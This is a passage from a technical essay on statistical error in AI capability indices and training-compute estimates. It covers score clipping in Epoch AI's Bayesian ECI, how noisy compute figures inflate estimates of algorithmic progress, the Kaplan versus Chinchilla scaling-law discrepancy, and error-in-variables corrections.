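Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It estimates that the highest ECI among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is above the trend before GPT-6 Astra.

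The spacing of the points depends on the assumed logistic shape, so a different S-shaped curve could change how much faster the recent trend looks. Selection can also affect the trend, because benchmark builders often keep problems that current AIs fail. Later AIs then score higher than they should, as in the example with eight AIs. Refitting the index with only the benchmarks older than each AI would show how much this selection matters.

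In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of the index. Barry, who wrote the announcement, says its advantages are better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between AIs. The model estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so an AI's 90% interval includes the uncertainty about how hard its benchmarks were. The two anchors have no uncertainty by definition, and every other interval is relative to them. The prior on difficulty is very wide, which avoids shrinkage but does little to constrain the estimate when a benchmark has only extreme scores. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI includes an AI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

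### Perfect scores

An AI that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 100%, which contain little information. In a toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, determines an AI's ECI to within 0.75 points. A score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points, because the curve is flat near the top and a large difference in capability changes the score very little. The toy model assumes equal noise at every score. In Epoch AI's model, the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, in proportion to $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, so a score of 95% is only 2.3 times less precise than one of 50%, compared with 5.3 times in the toy model.

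A score of exactly 100% causes the same trouble as a task that every AI solves, because the best-fitting capability is infinite. Epoch AI's model describes scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes scores of 0 and 1 to 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting. Tim H (2026) drew attention to the consequences of this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

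The beta formula explains the sensitivity. For a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, the middle of Epoch AI's prior, it gives how strongly a perfect score favours an expected score of 98% over one of 90%.

| How the model treats a score of 100% | Likelihood at 98%, relative to 90% |
|---|---|
| Clipped to 0.999 | about 1,000 |
| Clipped to 0.99 | about 12 |
| As 50 right answers out of 50 | 71 |

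Moving the cutoff by less than one percentage point changes the weight of the evidence by a factor of more than 80. The last row uses the number of questions, which the clipped score leaves out. A score of 50 out of 50 is weaker evidence than 1,000 out of 1,000, but clipping turns both into 0.999. A beta-binomial model would need no cutoff, because it works from the counts, and it also allows for other noise. Until the index uses such a model, refitting it with several cutoffs would show how much its estimates depend on the cutoff. This check matters most for the newest AIs, because they have the largest number of perfect scores.

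A single scale is an approximation, because a benchmark can be hard for one AI and easy for another of the same overall capability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the scale into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests, and adds groups of humans for comparison. Six of its ten fits agreed, but the other four converged on a different solution, which moved the dates at which AIs overtake the human groups by months to years. More axes can describe the AIs better, but they require estimating more parameters from the same results.

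METR has its own index, the MCI, whose modelling method Kinniment and colleagues describe in an appendix to their November 2026 update. An index built from AI results is attractive for a suite in which most long tasks have only a guessed time, because it can rank AIs on week-long tasks even if nobody knows how long those tasks really take. But until some AIs succeed at those tasks and others fail, the prior determines the tasks' estimated difficulty.

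## When the axis is estimated training compute

Researchers often plot a benchmark score, or an index such as the ECI, against the compute used to train each AI. The slope shows how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and researchers use it to work out how much progress came from better algorithms. Both results depend on compute figures that developers of leading AIs often keep secret.

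### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of training compute. According to its *Estimation* page, it prefers the 6ND formula, counting every pass through the data, because the formula doesn't require guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

If a developer describes only its hardware, Epoch AI has to assume the missing details. For the image model ImageGPT, OpenAI reported roughly 2,500 days of work on V100 chips, which can do 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used this format and reached 30% of the top speed, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, so the estimate could be too low by a factor of 1.7 for this reason alone. The arithmetic format can matter more, as with the medical language model MedBERT, whose developers didn't report the format they used. The choice of format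 could change that estimate by a factor of 4. An analyst who knows only the training budget also has to guess the price per chip-hour to convert the budget into chip-hours.

When little is known about an AI's training run, Epoch AI can infer the training compute from the AI's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using AIs whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the AI in question.

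Plotting scores against these inferred values is circular, because the values were themselves inferred from scores. Suppose a developer trains an AI with 10²⁵ FLOP, using algorithms three times as efficient as those behind the reference AIs. Its scores match those of a reference AI trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the procedure assigns it that amount. The new AI then lies on the reference AIs' curve, which hides its better algorithms. A dataset consisting only of such estimates would show a very tight relation between compute and capability, and no algorithmic progress. Epoch AI therefore tells users to exclude these estimates when studying how benchmark scores relate to compute, and its database records the estimation method so that they can.

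### How reliable the compute axis is

Epoch AI grades each entry by its uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. GPT-4's entry is graded "Speculative" because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

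If the errors are normal on a log scale, 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations. A factor of 10 is one order of magnitude, so the standard deviation for a Likely entry is 1/1.645 = 0.61 orders of magnitude. The reliability ratio also depends on how much the AIs' true compute varies:

| Grade | Standard deviation of the error | $r$ if true compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude | $r$ if it has half that |
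|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

A standard deviation of one order of magnitude in compute is realistic for a broad dataset. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models and found that those at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If compute is log-normally distributed, its standard deviation is 0.95 orders of magnitude.

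The last column shows the effect of keeping only frontier AIs, which narrows the range just as dropping the short tasks from a suite does. A tenfold error hardly changes which AI appears to have used the most compute when the true values range from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but it can move the smallest to the top when they range only from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Frontier developers also publish the least, so a study of the frontier may combine a narrow range with Speculative estimates, and its slope would then be less than a quarter of the true one.

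The grades are only a rough guide to the noise. Each grade reflects the most uncertain of an AI's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so an AI with well-known compute can get a poor grade because its dataset size is unknown. "Confident" also includes AIs whose developers published everything, for which the error may be close to zero.

### Noise that looks like algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is usually defined as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall by a factor of 1,000 in 6.3 years at the low estimate and in 1.7 years at the high one. A government that regulates training runs above a compute threshold would have to lower the threshold at the same rate.

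Noise in the compute axis can inflate these estimates. Let $c$ be the base-10 logarithm of an AI's true compute, $t$ its release date in years and $y$ its capability, with

$$y = a + k\,c + g\,t + \varepsilon$$

Here $k$ is the gain from ten times more compute, $g$ is the yearly gain at fixed compute, and $\varepsilon$ covers differences between AIs of the same date and compute. Algorithmic progress is $A = g/k$, in orders of magnitude per year. Compute also rises by $m$ orders of magnitude a year.

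The analyst knows release dates almost exactly but has noisy values of compute. Let $r$ now be the reliability ratio among AIs released at the same time. The fit then gives

$$k_{\text{naive}} = r\,k, \qquad g_{\text{naive}} = g + (1-r)\,k\,m$$

Noise weakens the compute coefficient, and because newer AIs use more compute, the date coefficient absorbs what is lost. The fit still gives the right total rate of progress, but credits too much of it to algorithms. Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives

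$$A_{\text{naive}} = \frac{A + m}{r} - m$$

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute of notable AIs has grown 4.1-fold a year, so $m$ = 0.61. If true algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year, the naive estimates are:

| Reliability ratio | Estimated algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold |
| 0.92 | 3.7-fold |
| 0.73 | 7.6-fold |
| 0.55 | 24-fold |
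| 0.40 | about 120-fold |

Noise alone could therefore produce a range of estimates as wide as the published range, although the studies also differ in method and data. The error would matter most if compute stopped growing. With $r$ = 0.73, the naive fit would then predict capability rising 35% faster than it actually would.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) derives a more general result for a different problem, in which developers choose how much data to use based on how good their algorithms are. The fit overstates algorithmic progress if developers with better algorithms use less data, and understates it if they use more. Noise in recorded compute is a special case of Whitfill's formula. An AI whose recorded compute is too high appears to have poor algorithms, so recorded compute and apparent algorithmic quality are negatively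 correlated, and the fit overstates progress. In practice, the bias from noise and the bias from developers' choices could add up or partly cancel.

### Do studies of algorithmic progress test for this?

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They acknowledge that developers scaled up compute and improved algorithms at the same time, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

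Their closest check on the horizontal axis was to change the definition of training data. The main analysis counts each token in the dataset once, even if the developer reused it. Counting repeated uses as well changed the halving time from 8.4 months to 3.5, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9 months. This version also dropped about 90 AIs with an unknown number of passes over the dataset. Assuming a single pass for those AIs brought the estimate back to 9.1 months. The check shows that the result depends on the treatment of missing data, but it doesn't measure the effect of random errors in the recorded sizes.

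Whitfill points out that the 2024 study estimated an exponent of 0.04 for the effect of more data, while experiments with fixed algorithms gave about 0.37. The estimate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so a first-pass calculation suggests an overstatement by a factor of nine. Random noise is unlikely to be the main cause, because its variance would have to be about eight times that of true dataset sizes among AIs of the same date. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the AIs in its data.

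In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues avoided most of the problem by estimating $k$ separately. They compared AIs of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, each of which Meta trained with a single recipe. They then held $k$ fixed and measured how capability at a given compute rose over time. With $k$ fixed, random errors in the other AIs' compute add scatter but no bias, provided they don't drift with release date. The central estimate was 6-fold a year. This approach loses precision because each family had only four AIs, and the families' different slopes led to estimates of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. Including the uncertainty in the trend for each slope, the range was 1-fold to 50-fold.

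They also tracked the AIs with the highest capability for their compute at each date, and estimated a rate of 9-fold a year. This selection favours AIs with underestimated compute, because they look unusually efficient.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) combined METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimated the effect of compute from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families and found algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37. Their formula subtracts the growth of compute from the growth of effective compute, so errors in the compute estimates that change over time bias the result. If those estimates went steadily from accurate to three times too high over three years, the formula would understate algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 a year.

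In the most direct test, Mertens and colleagues regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, on compute, release period and developer. For 16 large proprietary AIs, they had to use compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, so they repeated the analysis without those AIs. Compute remained the main driver of frontier performance.

However, dropping these AIs also changed the frontier. With them included, the best AI is GPT-4.5, trained with an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Without them, the best is DeepSeek V3, at about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. The contribution of compute to the improvement since Llama 2 therefore falls from 2.9 to 1.5 in log odds.

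The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 also shows how an error in compute can look like a property of the model. In the full analysis, the model-specific term falls by 1.3 between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which suggests that OpenAI used its compute inefficiently. At the fitted slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, an estimate ten times too high would account for 0.8 of the 1.3 drop.

The same applies to their finding that, within a developer and period, AIs at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Errors at the Likely grade would produce a 36-fold gap between equally efficient AIs, and errors at the Confident grade would produce a 5.5-fold gap. Most of the AIs in the dataset have published sizes, so much of the 41-fold gap is probably real.

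Splitting the major developers' AIs at the median compute gave slopes of 1.10 for the lower half and 0.47 for the upper half. Noisier compute estimates in the upper half would lower its slope, but they probably don't fully explain the difference. If all 16 AIs with estimated compute are among the 61 in the upper half, and true compute there has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the 90% errors on those estimates would need to exceed a factor of 70 for error alone to reduce a slope of 1.10 to 0.47. Returns to compute may really be lower at the top, at least on this benchmark.

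Even an exact figure for training compute may leave out computation that improved the AI. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small AI on the outputs of a larger one, and the small AI's figure excludes the compute used to train the larger one. Reasoning models also use extra compute while answering, which is why Mertens and colleagues excluded these models. If such omissions grow over time, they look like algorithmic progress, and correcting for random noise does not remove them.

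### A scaling law changed by counting

The disagreement between two influential scaling laws shows how much a systematic error in the axis can matter. Both laws give the best network size for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in the Chinchilla study, found a power of 0.50. With 1,000 times more compute, a developer following the first law would train a network 155 times larger, while one following the second would train a network 32 times larger on much more data.

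Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted. They had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers that the network processes, and the compute associated with them. Pearce and Song found that total parameters $N_T$ and non-embedding parameters $N$ follow

$$N_T = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

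Embeddings make up half of a network's total parameters when it has about 10 million non-embedding parameters, but less than 5% when it has a billion. Leaving them out of the compute estimate therefore moves small networks far to the left on a log axis and leaves large ones almost in place. Small networks then look too good for their compute, because some of the compute they use isn't counted. This makes the best network size at small budgets appear too small, which steepens the fitted line.

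To test this, Pearce and Song simulated training runs that followed the Chinchilla law, with networks from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, and analysed them with Kaplan's way of counting, which excludes embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published version of the Chinchilla constants they used. They then trained five small networks and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

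In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used over 900 real training runs and corrected one thing at a time. They examined the omission of compute from the network's last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into predictions of the next token. Leaving out this layer understates compute by about 10% for the larger networks and 90% for the smallest.

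| Step | Exponent on two datasets |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.84 and 0.86 |
| Counting the last layer | 0.71 and 0.70 |
| Shortening the warmup (the initial phase with a low learning rate) | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 and 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size | 0.50 and 0.52 |

Counting the last layer accounts for 40% to 50% of the total change, a smaller share than Pearce and Song's explanation implies. The rest comes from Kaplan's training settings, which worsened the results of small networks. In both studies, though, the counting error alone changes the exponent by more than 0.1.

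Porian and colleagues got the wrong exponents with Kaplan's method even though their line had an $R^2$ of at least 0.998. Neither the scatter nor the confidence interval revealed the error, whereas random noise would have shown up as scatter.

### Corrections for a straight line

For random errors, a straight line in log compute allows simpler corrections than a success curve does. Deming regression fits a line when both axes have errors. Ordinary least squares measures only the vertical distance from each point to the line. Deming regression also estimates each AI's true compute $x_i$, and chooses the line that minimises

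$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(w_i - x_i)^2}{\sigma_u^2} + \frac{(y_i - a - b\,x_i)^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right]$$

where $w_i$ is recorded log compute, $\sigma_u$ is its noise and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the vertical scatter. *A Novel Two-stage Deming Regression Framework with Applications to Association Analysis* (2024), a paper on clinical risks, describes a generalised version in which every observation has its own known error variances. Epoch AI's grades could supply the horizontal ones.

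The vertical variance is the difficult part because it has to include both noise in the scores and real differences in efficiency between AIs. Suppose the true slope is 1, true compute has a variance of 1, the errors are at the Likely grade and the vertical variance is 0.25. Least squares gives a slope of 0.73, while Deming regression with the full vertical variance gives 1. If the analyst counts only a score noise variance of 0.05, Deming regression treats the differences in efficiency as errors in compute and gives a slope of 1.18.

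A simpler formula avoids this because it needs only the noise in compute:

$$b = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(w, y)}{\operatorname{var}(w) - \sigma_u^2}$$

For a few AIs, both the hardware and the size of the training run may be public. An analyst can then estimate compute twice, once from each. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the spread of the differences between them measures the noise, as repeated baselines do for human completion times.

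To separate compute from algorithms, the analyst also has to include release dates. A maximum-likelihood fit can treat each AI's true compute as unknown and scattered around the average for its date, and estimate all the coefficients together. A Bayesian version adds priors and includes the remaining uncertainty in the result. Suppose a Speculative estimate puts an AI at 10²⁷ FLOP, while AIs of its date average 10²⁶ with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Before the AI's scores are included, the model's estimate is 10^26.55, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the only compute estimate came from benchmark scores, the analyst should leave it out and treat the AI's compute as missing, so that the scores count only once.

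The two studies by Ho and colleagues and the study by Mertens and colleagues treat recorded compute as exact in their main fits. Rearranging the formula for naive progress gives a true rate of $A = r(A_{\text{naive}} + m) - m$, which shows roughly what a correction would do. The 2024 study reports a halving time of 8.4 months, so $A_{\text{naive}}$ is 0.43 orders of magnitude a year. It cites a doubling time of about 6 months for compute, so $m$ is about 0.60 orders a year. If compute varies by one order of magnitude among AIs of the same date, correcting for errors at the Confident grade lengthens the halving time to 10.3 months, which is within the study's interval. Correcting for errors at the Likely grade lengthens it to 24 months, which is well outside the interval. The 10.3-month figure is more plausible for a dataset drawn mainly from research papers that report parameters and data.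 The calculation is approximate because the study fits parameters and data separately.

All these corrections assume classical error. Epoch AI sometimes fills in missing details by comparison with typical training runs, which pulls estimates toward the average and makes the error partly Berkson. Berkson error doesn't bias the slope of a fitted straight line. If all the error were Berkson, applying the correction with $r$ = 0.73 would reduce a correct estimate of progress from 3-fold a year to 1.5-fold.
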